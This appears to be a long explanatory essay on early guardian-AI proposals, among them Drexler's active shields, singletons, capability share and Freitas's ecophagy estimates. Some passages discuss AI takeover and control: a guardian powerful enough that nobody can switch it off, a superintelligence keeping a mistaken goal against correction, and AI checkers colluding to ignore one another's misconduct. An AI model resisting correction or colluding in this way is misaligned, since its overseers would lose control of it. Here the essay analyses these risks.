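# Early Proposals for Protective Superintelligence: Active Shields, the Sysop and the AI Nanny

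## The problem these proposals were meant to solve

A guardian AI is an AI whose main task is to protect people from dangerous technology, other AIs or other people. Engineers, philosophers and AI researchers have published designs for one since 1986, and the best-known designs were motivated by the same worry. As technology advances, a small group or a single machine can do more and more damage, while the police, courts, armies and treaties that restrain dangerous people today work slowly and mostly after the fact.

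In some narrow settings, machines already act faster than their human supervisors can respond. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when rapid automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices before any human supervisor could react. This example is mild because an exchange can halt trading and reopen, whereas people could not pause a weapon that spreads by itself.

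Competition makes the slowness worse. A government that sees the danger in a technology may still build it because it expects its rivals to. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler opened this line of thought with *Engines of Creation*. In the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2007) expected the technology race to continue even if nobody wanted it, unless a global catastrophe or a system of controls covering every country stopped it. He reasoned that each step brings its own benefits, in better medicines, materials or weapons, so nobody has a motive to stop at any particular one. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom holds much the same view of very advanced AI, that people will probably build it sooner or later if they can. The case for a guardian depends heavily on this premise, because a ban that governments could agree on and keep would make a guardian much less necessary.

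### Assemblers and replicators

The danger Drexler had in mind came from manufacturing. Ordinary industry handles atoms in bulk, by cutting, melting and mixing, and even a microchip is crude on the scale of molecules. Living cells build more precisely. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads a strand of RNA much as an old machine tool read punched tape, and joins small molecules in the order the strand specifies.

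An assembler is Drexler's hypothetical machine that would do this with a far wider range of materials. It would hold a workpiece, bring a small reactive molecule against a chosen spot so that a bond forms, and repeat this, a few atoms at a time, until the object was complete. He argues that such machines are possible because cells already contain working molecular machines, and engineers could combine parts like these into more complex ones. He also answers the objection that heat would shake so small a device into making errors. He says the DNA-copying machinery in some cells makes fewer than one mistake in 100 billion operations, thanks to enzymes that proofread the copy.

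Biology shows that molecular machines can work, but it is weaker evidence for the machine Drexler wanted, which would build with diamond or metal rather than protein. He concedes that no cell makes diamond fibre. He expected these developments to spread across the world within ten to fifty years. Forty years after the book appeared, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

An assembler could build another assembler, which would make it a replicator, a machine or organism that makes copies of itself. Bacteria are replicators, and so are viruses such as the T4 phage, which injects its DNA into a bacterium and uses the cell's machinery to make more phages. Replicators are dangerous because they can multiply exponentially. If one machine and all its copies each made a new copy every hour, there would be about 16.8 million of them after a day, as long as material and energy lasted. A single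 accident or hostile builder could start the process, and a parliament that needed a week to meet would act far too late to stop it.

### Superintelligence, takeoff and Friendly AI

By the early 2000s, the worry had widened from self-copying machines to include machines that think. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most capable humans at almost everything a mind can do, including scientific discovery, sound judgement and dealing with other people. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either. They achieve what no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and they do worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

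In the guardian proposals, superintelligence is a danger to guard against and, for some authors, also the only guard strong enough. It could be either because of what it could invent. Bostrom expects the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, including molecular manufacturing and weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". He therefore prefers that superintelligence come before advanced nanotechnology, because people would have to face the risk of superintelligence in either case, and a well-made one could then deal with the dangers of nanotechnology.

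How much warning there would be depends on the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom thinks that it might take days and not years, on the ground that reaching the human level looks much harder than going on from there. Sotala and Yampolskiy list three ways in which AI might suddenly become far more capable or numerous:

- a conceptual breakthrough that lets the same AI run on much less hardware
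- AIs using fast computers to design still faster ones
- AIs crossing a threshold of ability beyond which they can improve their own software at an increasing pace

None of these routes is certain, and a takeoff could be slow or spread over many companies and countries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), planned for a fast one. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, he considered an extremely rapid takeoff both the most likely outcome and the prudent one to assume.

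That assumption shapes Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI, an AI whose goals stay good for humans while it improves itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applies the term to any AI able to make real-world plans and to everything more advanced, "perhaps far beyond". The builders therefore must not rely on the AI being unintelligent or holding false beliefs, because those safeguards stop working as it grows. They should also assume that nobody will be able to restrain it by force, so its safety has to come from its goals.

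The builders also can't write out every action in advance. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer deaths. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side causes fewer accidents and send the cars there. The example is convenient because checking the facts settles the dispute, and Yudkowsky admits he could think of no interesting real dispute that people had argued so cleanly.

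### Singletons

If one AI project did pull far ahead of everyone else, the result might be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere.

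Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean more than a world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a tyranny, a superintelligent machine that no one else can thwart, or even a set of norms that enforce themselves. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people follow the code and can tell who doesn't, the holdouts do better by joining, and eventually everyone acts in concert although no one is in charge. Calling that an "agency" stretches the word, but Bostrom accepts this because he wants one name for every arrangement able to solve global coordination problems, including arms races.

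A singleton also need not interfere in daily life. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent one might be almost undetectable, acting as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as basic security while its inhabitants pursued their own very different goals. Several guardian proposals call for something close to this.

He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main evidence is the long growth of human organisation from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. One planet's history is weak evidence for a general trend, and he leaves the question open. Widespread cryptography, for instance, might make some centralised singletons harder to form. The alternative is a multipolar world, with several independent centres of power and none able to dominate the rest. A guardian could protect people in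 such a world without ruling them, for example by stopping one class of weapon while governments went on competing in everything else.

### Capability share

Whether a guardian can do its job depends first on its capability share, which is how much of the world's total power to act (intelligence, computing, industry, weapons) it holds compared with those it must restrain. The share it needs depends on whether it must outmatch one attacker, a coalition, or everyone else combined.

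A made-up example shows how much these standards differ. In it, five rivals hold 20, 15, 15, 10 and 10 units of capability, 70 in all. The table gives the share of the world's total capability, including the guardian's own, that the guardian must exceed to meet each standard. One column covers the case where stopping an attack takes as much capability as mounting it, and the other covers the case where it takes three times as much.

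| Whom the guardian must outmatch | Rivals' units | Share needed at equal cost | Share needed at triple cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest single rival | 20 | 22% | 46% |
| The two strongest together | 35 | 33% | 60% |
| All five together | 70 | 50% | 75% |

If defense took as many units as attack, a guardian with 30 units could hold off any one rival but would lose to the two strongest together. If defense took three times as many, the guardian could not stop even the strongest rival alone. Taken literally, "any coalition" includes all the rivals together, so a guardian can have less than the bottom row shows only if there is good reason to think that some alliances will never form.

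Shares of capability also change over time, depending on the takeoff. If a project starts with 10% of the world's capability and doubles its strength every month, while everyone else doubles once a year, it passes half of the total after about three and a half months and three quarters after a little over five. If everyone else doubles monthly too, the project stays at 10% however fast the technology moves. To give one guardian a commanding lead, a takeoff must be both fast and confined to a single project.

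A proposal that omits the share of computing power it requires leaves out much of what would be needed to carry it out. That share is still a crude measure, because computing power does not convert neatly into weapons, and a weak group with one hidden replicator may be more dangerous than a strong state in plain view.

### Legitimacy

A guardian could be strong enough to protect people and still be one that nobody should accept. Legitimacy here means that the people subject to a guardian have good reason to accept its authority, given who authorised it, what limits it, and who can correct it or end it.

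Authorisation is a problem from the start, because whoever builds the system chooses its goals. Bostrom warns that the developers might have it serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. A well-meaning team could also get the goals wrong. His best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

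Limits concern what the guardian may enforce. A guardian that only blocks mass-casualty weapons restricts people far less than one that also settles disputes or polices ordinary crime. But a narrow task can still require wide powers. To be sure that nobody anywhere is building a dangerous replicator, a guardian may have to inspect many private workshops.

The hardest part is correcting a singleton that goes wrong. Bostrom notes that when a single country goes wrong today, the rest of the world supplies remedies: rivals overtake it, neighbours intervene, some of its people leave, ideas filter in from abroad, and more successful societies offer a model for reform. A bad singleton would have no other societies outside it to provide these remedies. "All the eggs are in one basket", and with good enough surveillance a bad singleton might last for ever. He adds that a good singleton might lower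 this risk by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it.

The two tests conflict because a guardian that can defeat everyone together can also defeat everyone who has a sound reason to switch it off. The guardian's own reasoning may not correct it either. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with a clear top goal will not choose to change that goal, since doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved. He offers this as reassurance that a friendly system will stay friendly, but it also implies that a system with a slightly mistaken goal will keep it. A designer can try to build a willingness to accept correction into the guardian's goals from the start, or can leave others enough power to overrule it. The second option gives the guardian a smaller share of capability and so weakens its protection.

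### The proposals in order

- 1986: Drexler's *Engines of Creation* proposes active shields, automated defences that seek out and disable dangerous replicators.
- 2001: Yudkowsky describes the Sysop, a single superintelligence that acts as the operating system of inhabited space and blocks coercion.
- 2004: Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* revises his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at.
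- 2011–12: Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposes the AI Nanny, a moderately superhuman AI that watches over the world for a limited period and delays anything more powerful.
- 2022 onwards: several writers spread the work over many guardians. Among their proposals are the "multipolar active shields" of the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter from the nonprofit that Drexler once chaired.

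## Drexler's active shields: automated defence against replicating machines

Drexler called his defence against replicators an "active shield" to distinguish it from a fixed wall, which he thought an organised and malicious attacker would eventually get through. He sets out the engineering in chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, "Engines of Destruction", and the politics in chapter 12, "Strategies and Survival".

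Drexler begins with what replicators could do to a world without defences. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day could crowd out real plants with inedible foliage. Tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. Nanotechnologists came to call this the "gray goo" problem, and *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a later paper by Robert Freitas, quotes the same warning. Drexler writes that such replicators could easily be unstoppable, "at least if we made no preparation".

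### Buying time

A destructive replicator is far simpler to design than a system that stops it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Assemblers would also have to build the shield, so nobody could make it until the weapon was already possible. Drexler therefore expects a dangerous interval before the shield is ready, and his first tactics only delay the moment when someone else can exploit that interval.

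Drexler uses the term "leading force" for whichever organisation or group of governments first builds assemblers. He assumes some government would control it, because assemblers matter so much to military power. He also asks the reader to pretend for a while that well-meaning people decide its policy.

Drexler worries least about accidents. The leading force could keep its early replicators behind several walls or in orbit, and design them so that they couldn't survive outside. A counter could stop each line of replicators after a fixed number of copies. The machines could depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory. They could also carry several copies of their instructions and compare them, correcting copying errors before the errors spread. An engineered machine would lack the abilities that bacteria evolved for living in the wild unless somebody put them in.

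Twenty years later, in his letter for the anniversary edition, Drexler went further and said that tiny self-replicating machines are unnecessary because a desktop factory would be simpler and more efficient. He estimated that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products within hours. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release for a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, likewise calls the fear of grey goo "overactive". Such factories would make an accident much less likely, but they would do little to stop someone from deliberately designing a free-living replicator, and that threat is the main reason for having a shield.

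Theft and imitation are harder to prevent than accidents, because the opponents can think. To weaken their motive, the leading force would hand out limited assemblers. These would make only what their programs specify, such as houses, computers or medical devices, and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or never. Reprogramming one would take special tools that only an assembler could make. People could then have most of the wealth that assemblers could produce without owning a machine that can make weapons.

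Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers that they could program freely, so Drexler describes a sealed laboratory, about the size of a thumb, that plugs into a computer. The working space at its centre is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. Around it are layers of sensors, a charge of metal and oxidiser, and a thick shell of diamond composite. Any attempt to drill in would trip the sensors and ignite the charge, which would burn hotter than any material can survive while the shell contained the pressure. Only information can leave the laboratory. If a user came up with something useful, limited assemblers could make it outside after the public had reviewed its safety.

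Sealed laboratories would contain dangerous replicators but spread the knowledge of how to design them. A user who perfected one could leave with the design and wait for someone to build an unrestricted assembler.

The leading force would also hide how it had built the first assemblers. In Drexler's scenario, protein machines build the first crude assemblers and are then obsolete, so the leading force could destroy the protein designs without slowing its own work. It could also divide up the original project so that nobody knew more than a small part of it. Drexler doesn't expect the secret to last, because he thinks people who want power will keep trying and eventually succeed.

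### Developing the shield

With the time it had gained, the leading force would run both sides of a small-scale arms race. Engineers, biologists, hobbyists, programmers and automated design systems would build threats and shields inside sealed laboratories of various sizes and test them against one another to find the minimum defence that reliably wins. The only rules would be the starting conditions, the laws of nature and the walls of the laboratory. Drexler takes the idea for these contests from EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that evolved winning fleets for a naval war game.

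Promising shields would go on to larger tests in Earthlike environments in space. Those that performed best would then spread through the environment on Earth and work like white blood cells, recognising dangerous replicators and destroying them before they multiplied very far. Drexler's aim at this stage is the fairly modest one of protecting people and the biosphere from the worst that a handful of loose replicators could do.

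Opening the contest to hobbyists as well as official laboratories would probably reveal many flaws that a closed team would miss. But its value depends on players submitting their best attacks, and someone who planned to attack the real shield would have a strong reason to withhold a winning replicator. A test space no wider than a hair also cannot reproduce a forest or a season's weather, so the tests in orbit would have to catch every fault that appears only over large areas or long periods.

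### Why Drexler expected defence to win

Drexler admits that nobody could yet describe the threats or the shields in detail, but he argues that people can know a thing is possible before they know how to do it. His main evidence is biology. Cells use molecular machines against viruses, and bodies use white blood cells against bacteria. After a billion years, these defences have still not been overcome. Societies similarly defend themselves with police and armies.

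Drexler sees no reason why defence should fail. Attacker and defender use similar machinery, so the attacker has no inherent advantage, while the defender is on home ground, with prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies. Likewise, an immune system that recognises a germ can draw on the resources of the whole body. A shield could also act as soon as a threat appeared, without waiting while an enemy built up an arsenal.

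The biological evidence is weaker than Drexler's argument requires. It shows that defence succeeds often enough for species to last, but individual organisms die of infections all the time, and Drexler concedes that failures are common. A species survives these deaths because other members live on, whereas a shield around the only inhabited planet must never fail completely. Human attackers would also study a shield to find its gaps, which bacteria don't do with the immune system. Police and armies do face intelligent opponents, and their record is more mixed.

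Defending home ground also has a disadvantage, because the attacker chooses the place and time, so the shield must be everywhere. A stockpile on another continent is little use against machines that double in number every hour.

Drexler's proposal also depends heavily on the assumption that one power will gain a decisive lead. He says that the outcome of an open-ended arms race between powers with assemblers would be hard to predict. He expects the world to avoid one, because the leading force will probably gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage first. If the outcome of a race is in doubt, that force will probably use its advantage to make sure that no opponent catches up. The shields would then be in roughly the position of a police force, facing only what someone could gather in secret inside the protected territory rather than an enemy with the resources of half a continent.

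The plan therefore requires the leading force to outmatch every rival state for a time, and perhaps all of them together. The shield that follows only has to outmatch what a hidden workshop could build. If the leading force never achieved that dominance, the shield would have to withstand a national arsenal, and the argument from home ground gives little assurance that it could.

The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from the later book *Unbounding the Future* (1991), describes a gloomier scenario. Military strategists keep finding ways for a technologically superior power to strike first in safety, while defences seem "possible in principle, but not in time". They also see that molecular manufacturing would protect well against older weapons. Even a leak-proof missile shield looks practical when the defenders have far better technology and a thousandfold cost advantage.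 An invented scenario isn't evidence about the real balance between attack and defence, but this one rests on the same assumption that defence is easy against a much weaker enemy.

### A million years of engineering in one year

Drexler's most ambitious claim in chapter 11 is that if the leading force had automated engineering systems a million times faster than human engineers, and used them for one year, it could base its shields on a million years' worth of engineering advance. He thinks this might be enough to explore the limits of the possible and build a reliable shield against every physically possible threat.

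The arithmetic works only if every part of engineering speeds up by the same factor. Suppose human engineers spend 90% of a project's time on design and calculation, and the other 10% on physical work such as preparing materials, running experiments and testing prototypes. Making design a million times faster removes almost all of the 90% but leaves the 10%. The project then goes about ten times faster, so a year brings about ten years of progress.

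| Share of ordinary project time that physical work takes | Advance in one year if only design is a million times faster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 1% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 years |
| One part in a million | about 500,000 years |
| None | 1,000,000 years |

One part in a million is about 32 seconds of physical work in a year-long project.

Assemblers would also speed up the physical work, which supports the claim. Very small parts can move very fast, millions of sealed laboratories could run tests side by side, and simulation could replace some experiments. But running tests side by side doesn't shorten any single test, so testing how a shield affects soil bacteria over a growing season would still take the whole season. Engineers also need measurements from real experiments to check whether a simulation is accurate.

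The history of molecular manufacturing gives some reason to doubt that design is the slow part. Drexler published detailed designs in *Nanosystems* in 1992. By his account, a US National Research Council committee later found that properties such as error rates and speed of operation "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". Its 2006 report called for experiments. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* repeats the common criticism that very little experimental progress has followed the book, but adds that much of the theory behind computers and rockets also came decades before anyone built a working version. Politics was partly to blame, since Drexler says the subject was taboo among American funders for a decade. Even so, faster design would probably not have helped much.

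A far smaller gain might be enough for the shield's ordinary work, since a lead of a hundred years over a hidden workshop would be enormous. Drexler needs something close to the full millionfold gain to support the much stronger claim that a shield could defend against every physically possible threat.

### Redundancy, and the fault that every cable shares

A shield would have to keep working as its parts wore out and radiation damaged them. Drexler's solution is redundancy, which he illustrates with a suspension bridge that needs five cables to stay up. Each cable breaks about once a year, at random, and a repair crew takes a day to replace it. A bridge with exactly five cables falls at the first break, but one with spares falls only if enough cables break on the same day to leave fewer than five.

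With six cables, two must break on the same day. Each cable has a 1 in 365 chance of breaking on any day, and there are 15 possible pairs, so the daily chance of two breaking is about 15 × (1/365)², or 1 in 8,900. That gives an expected life of about 24 years. With ten cables, six must break on one day, and with fifteen, eleven must. Drexler's calculation omits the possibility of a single fault that breaks all the cables at once. The last column of the table adds such a fault, with a daily chance of 1 in 10,000.

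| Cables fitted | Expected life if cables break independently | Expected life with the shared fault added |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 days | 73 days |
| 6 | 24 years | 13 years |
| 10 | 31 billion years | 27 years |
| 15 | 3 × 10²² years | 27 years |

Drexler gives lower figures for the independent case, of about ten years for six cables, over ten million years for ten, and over ten thousand times the age of the Earth for fifteen. The six-cable figures differ partly because of what counts as the same day. If the bridge fails whenever a second cable breaks within 24 hours of the first, even after midnight, its expected life drops to about 12 years. On either set of figures, a few spare cables turn a useless bridge into one that should last millions of years.

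The shared fault, which might be an earthquake, a bad batch of steel or a mistake in the anchorage, undoes nearly all of this. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking each day, the average wait for it is 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and the bridge's expected life can be no longer than that, however many cables it has. To reach an expected life of 10,000 years, the engineers would have to cut the chance of the shared fault to about 1 in 3.65 million per day, and extra cables would not reduce it.

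Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. A shield would be very vulnerable to it because its trillion devices would share one design, like bridge cables from the same mill. If the design fails to recognise some kind of replicator, every copy will too. Faults in the bridge example also arise by chance, but an attacker would search for a shield's faults, so the rate of past failures might be a poor guide to the danger.

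Drexler notes that a dozen redundant parts do no good if they share a fatal design error. His remedies are patient testing and design diversity. To make transport between two islands reliable, he suggests, engineers should build two bridges of different designs, well apart, and then add a tunnel, a ferry and a pair of airports, rather than keep adding cables to one bridge.

### AI systems that check AI systems

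Design diversity means giving the same job to several systems that different people built in different ways. Drexler cites work at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which several programmers worked on the same problem independently and their programs voted on the answer. If one program has a bug, the others can outvote it.

Drexler applies the idea to AI. An advanced AI would have many parts, some that propose ideas and others that criticise and reject them, including parts that reject actions on ethical grounds. In science, many people likewise propose ideas and many others attack them. Constitutional checks and balances are meant to make governments more reliable in the same way. Drexler expects people to have intelligent machines check and balance one another. He reasons that if institutions can control one another, AI systems probably can too.

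Drexler's shield against replicators consists of nanomachines, and he likens them to white blood cells, which don't need general intelligence. He does not describe the shield as a superintelligence. AI's role is to help design the machines and to compete in the laboratory contests. He separately warns that advanced AI systems working together might out-think whole societies and displace people. He wants people to find ways to "make them law-abiding citizens", and he looks to diverse designs and mutual checking to make such systems trustworthy.

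The evidence for the two arguments also differs. Cells defend themselves against molecular replicators, so the argument about nanomachines has a roughly comparable working precedent. The argument about AI relies on a looser comparison with courts, governments and scientists. Those checks work partly because the people on each side have similar abilities. A judge can usually understand what a minister has done, but an AI might not recognise a harmful plan made by a much more capable one.

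Diversity helps to the extent that the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose three AI systems review designs for safety, and each misses 1 dangerous design in 100. If their mistakes are independent and the majority decides, about 1 dangerous design in 3,400 gets through. Now suppose that half of each system's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. About 1 in 200 then gets through, and adding a hundred more systems with the same blind spot would hardly change that. This is the same problem as the bridge's shared fault. Researchers have since measured how often different AI models make the same errors.

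Unlike cables, AI systems can communicate, so two with a common interest might also fail together by ignoring each other's misconduct. Drexler's argument therefore holds only if the systems differ in their goals as well as in their programming.

### Oppressive states and totalitarian policing

The discussion so far has assumed that well-meaning people control the leading force, but Drexler is far from sure that they would. Before he discusses shields, he describes what a state could do with assemblers and AI. It could fill people's surroundings with tiny surveillance devices and use speech-understanding software to listen to everyone, without employing half the population as listeners. It could also use medical nanomachines to sedate or alter whole populations.

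A state with robots and AI to do its work could also dispense with people. Even brutal rulers have needed workers, and that need has given their subjects some protection. Without that need, a state that existed to exploit people might kill them. Drexler concludes that the world must not let an oppressive state take the lead.

The same fear makhim reject the obvious alternative to a shield, stopping anyone else from ever building an assembler. Only detailed, totalitarian policing of the whole world could do that indefinitely. He thinks such policing by anything like a modern government would be about as dangerous as the assemblers it was meant to prevent. He also doubts that people would stay vigilant forever.

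A shield is meant to be less oppressive because it targets replicators and leaves people alone. But machines that can search every room for a dangerous device are close to the surveillance network Drexler fears. The difference is in what the machines record and whom they report to. People living under a shield would have good reason to accept it only if they, or someone they trusted, could check both.

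### Unilateral advantage, balance of power and cooperation

Chapter 12 is about who should build the shield and on what terms. Drexler first considers ways to stop the research and concludes that none would work. If one country bans it, a more repressive one may take the lead. A worldwide ban would have no natural cutoff, because biochemistry and computing lead towards the dangerous technologies in small, useful steps. Inspectors would also struggle to find microscopic replicators or hidden software. To impose a ban by force, one power would have to conquer nuclear-armed rivals, and everyone else would then have to trust it not to do the research itself.

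Drexler is also wary of an all-out unilateral effort. He thinks the democracies probably couldn't keep so large a project secret for years. The Soviet leaders, the opponents he had in mind in 1986, would hear of it and fear a decisive weapon, and they might attack while they still could. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base an AI policy on a similar reaction. Under their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and this threat is supposed to deter such bids. Hendrycks et al. consider such sabotage relatively easy. If assembler projects were also relatively easy to sabotage, a leading force might never get its year of undisturbed work, though a small laboratory could well be harder to find than a large AI project.

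Drexler thinks a balance of power would be no safer. During the Cold War, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance. With fast replicators or advanced AI, he thinks, a lag of a single day could be fatal. He assumes that AI could do engineering a million times faster than humans, so one day would equal about 2,700 years of human work. If the need for physical tests limited the gain to a hundredfold, a day's lag would equal only about three months of human work, and a balance would be much less hopeless. The shield's strength depends on the same speed, so a reader who doubts that the shield would be so strong should also be less sure that a balance would be so fragile.

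Drexler is more sympathetic to cooperative development, in which the two sides share tools and information so that neither gets ahead. He suggests it might even be easier to negotiate than arms control, which makes enemies within each side by cancelling projects. Cooperation would create projects, and engineers on both sides already share the language of mathematics and diagrams. He cites the joint American and Soviet space mission of the mid-1970s as an example. Verifying an arms treaty on these technologies would also require each side's experts to work inside the other's laboratories, which is itself close to cooperation.

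But equal strength would not make the two sides safe. If two evenly matched gunmen have their weapons drawn, either can still remove the threat from the other by shooting first. A deal between two blocs also would not protect against other countries, hobbyists or accidents. In Drexler's view, joint work is worthwhile if it produces shields, but could be disastrous if it gives both sides new weapons without a defence.

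Drexler proposes a mixed strategy in which the democracies keep a large enough lead that they don't panic and cut corners, and use the time to develop shields. They should work through institutions that are as open as the task allows, invite Soviet participation, and avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. He would welcome cooperation but thinks the plan could probably work without it.

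This is hard to reconcile with chapter 11, where the leading force probably uses its strength to ensure that nobody catches up. Reading the earlier passage as a forecast and the later one as advice removes the contradiction in the wording, but not the practical problem. The shield is only sure to work if its enemies are weak, and Drexler doesn't explain how a leader could stop a hostile state from building assemblers without entering or attacking its laboratories. A shield for the whole biosphere would also have to operate inside that state's borders, which its government might well see as a threat to its control. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* later tried to keep the shields without the single leader.

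Drexler uses missile defence as an example of a shield that rivals might accept. He imagines an automated system in space that fires only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side launched them. No general could use it to blockade space or support a smaller attack. Other countries could inspect its key designs, components and main production steps to confirm what it would do, without learning everything about how to make it. Drexler here extends the term "active shield" to any automated or partly automated system that protects without threatening.

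Because nobody commands an active shield from day to day, it is reassuring but also difficult to correct. Drexler wants the institutions behind the shields to have strong checks and balances, stay open to public scrutiny, and be slow to change their objectives, so that even opponents can have some confidence in them. Slowness would make it harder for a new government to turn the shield into a weapon, but it would also hold back people who had discovered a fault and wanted the shield switched off. Such a fault might be urgent, since a shield could mistake living things for its targets, as the computer scientist Bill Joy later warned.

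## Objections to active shields, and attempts to calculate whether they could work

The best-known objection to Drexler's shield is that it might cause the damage it is supposed to prevent. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, raised it in *Wired* in April 2000. He thought nothing could stop a shield from attacking the biosphere, much as the body's defences attack healthy tissue in an autoimmune disease. He also doubted that anyone could build one in time. He preferred "relinquishment", or giving up research on the most dangerous technologies, and cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

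In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that these technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better response. He answered the autoimmune objection in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. A human immune system can attack the body, he wrote, but nobody would be better off without one, because an unprotected person would die within weeks.

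Kurzweil's comparison with the immune system works best when the threat is constant, as microbes are for the body. Nobody has yet encountered a free-living artificial replicator, so a shield released early would bring its own risks before any benefit. The comparison is a good reason to design a shield in advance, but a weaker reason to release it early.

### Random and systematic mistakes

The harm from an autoimmune fault would depend on the kind of mistake. Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, gives the most detailed figures in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He considers a fleet of microscopic monitors that would visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, and estimates that there are 3 × 10²⁶ such cells.

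Suppose each visit carried a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying a healthy cell. The monitors would then kill about 3 × 10¹⁴ cells a year, roughly the number in three human bodies, but spread so thinly over the planet that nobody would notice. If the monitors mistook some structure in wheat for part of a replicator, however, they would attack wheat everywhere. Joy's objection is therefore strongest when applied to common-cause failures like this one.

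Freitas's main protection is to use defenders that cannot copy themselves. Factories would make them beforehand, and the size of a faulty batch would limit the harm it could do. But the stockpile could run out. According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a blog post by a colleague of Drexler's at the Foresight Institute, Kurzweil thought that people would still need self-replicating machines as a defence against malevolent ones. Such defenders could multiply to match an attack, but they could also keep multiplying after they malfunctioned.

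A possible compromise is the "broadcast architecture", which the 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, recommends for safe replication. The machines do not carry the full instructions for copying themselves and must receive them from an outside transmitter. Switching off the transmitter would stop a faulty shield from growing, but it would also stop a working one, so an attacker would have good reason to jam or destroy the transmitter first.

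### Waste heat as a speed limit

Freitas mainly examines whether anyone would notice an attack in time. He calls the danger "global ecophagy", in which replicators consume the biosphere. He estimates that the simplest replicator able to do this would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. The descendants of one such machine could consume all living matter in a little over two hours if nothing slowed them down.

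Distance gives little protection either. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single site would take about a month to cover the Earth, but if an attacker released them at a million evenly spaced sites, they would take only 40 minutes.

Heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicators gives off about 100 megajoules of waste heat, roughly five times what burning a kilogram of wood releases. He puts the mass of all living things at about 5 trillion tonnes, so converting all of it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth radiates more heat into space as it warms, and by his formula a planet 4°C warmer sheds about 10¹⁶ extra watts. At that rate, it would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months, to shed the heat from the conversion.

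Replicators that worked faster would heat the planet more and be detected sooner. Freitas assumes that climate scientists would immediately notice warming of around 4°C, and concludes that there would be plenty of time to respond. The table converts his results from seconds and shows how much they depend on the assumed waste heat.

| Waste heat per kilogram | Shortest time with 4°C of warming | Shortest time if the Earth heats to the boiling point of water |
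|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | about 20 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas defends the top row by arguing that nobody knows how to design anything close to the bottom one. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ was possible in theory with nearly reversible chemistry, but a machine that must digest every kind of living tissue would probably waste far more. Freitas also doubts that early nanotechnology would be much more efficient than natural enzymes, and he calculates that plants and other photosynthetic organisms use about 38 MJ to fix a kilogram of carbon. At that efficiency, the 20 months would shrink to about eight.

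The 20-month estimate depends nearly as much on another assumption, that converting each kilogram of the biosphere takes 100 MJ. Freitas estimates elsewhere that the biosphere's carbon would yield replicators weighing only 23% as much as the biosphere itself. If the energy is counted only for the finished machines, the time falls to between four and five months. That may still be enough warning to use an existing defence, but it would hardly be enough to invent one.

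The heat must also be detectable where people are monitoring for it. Freitas concedes that the oceans could absorb all of it with almost no rise in temperature if it mixed evenly. He argues that it would instead stay near the foliage the machines were eating, because air conducts heat badly. He leaves the detailed effects of moving air to later research.

An attacker could avoid the thermal alarm by having replicators consume the biosphere slowly, but they would still have to outpace its natural regrowth. Freitas estimates that this would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year. An attack at those rates would take between 10 and 250 years, long enough for inspectors sampling soil and water to find it.

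### Dust, seabeds and rocks

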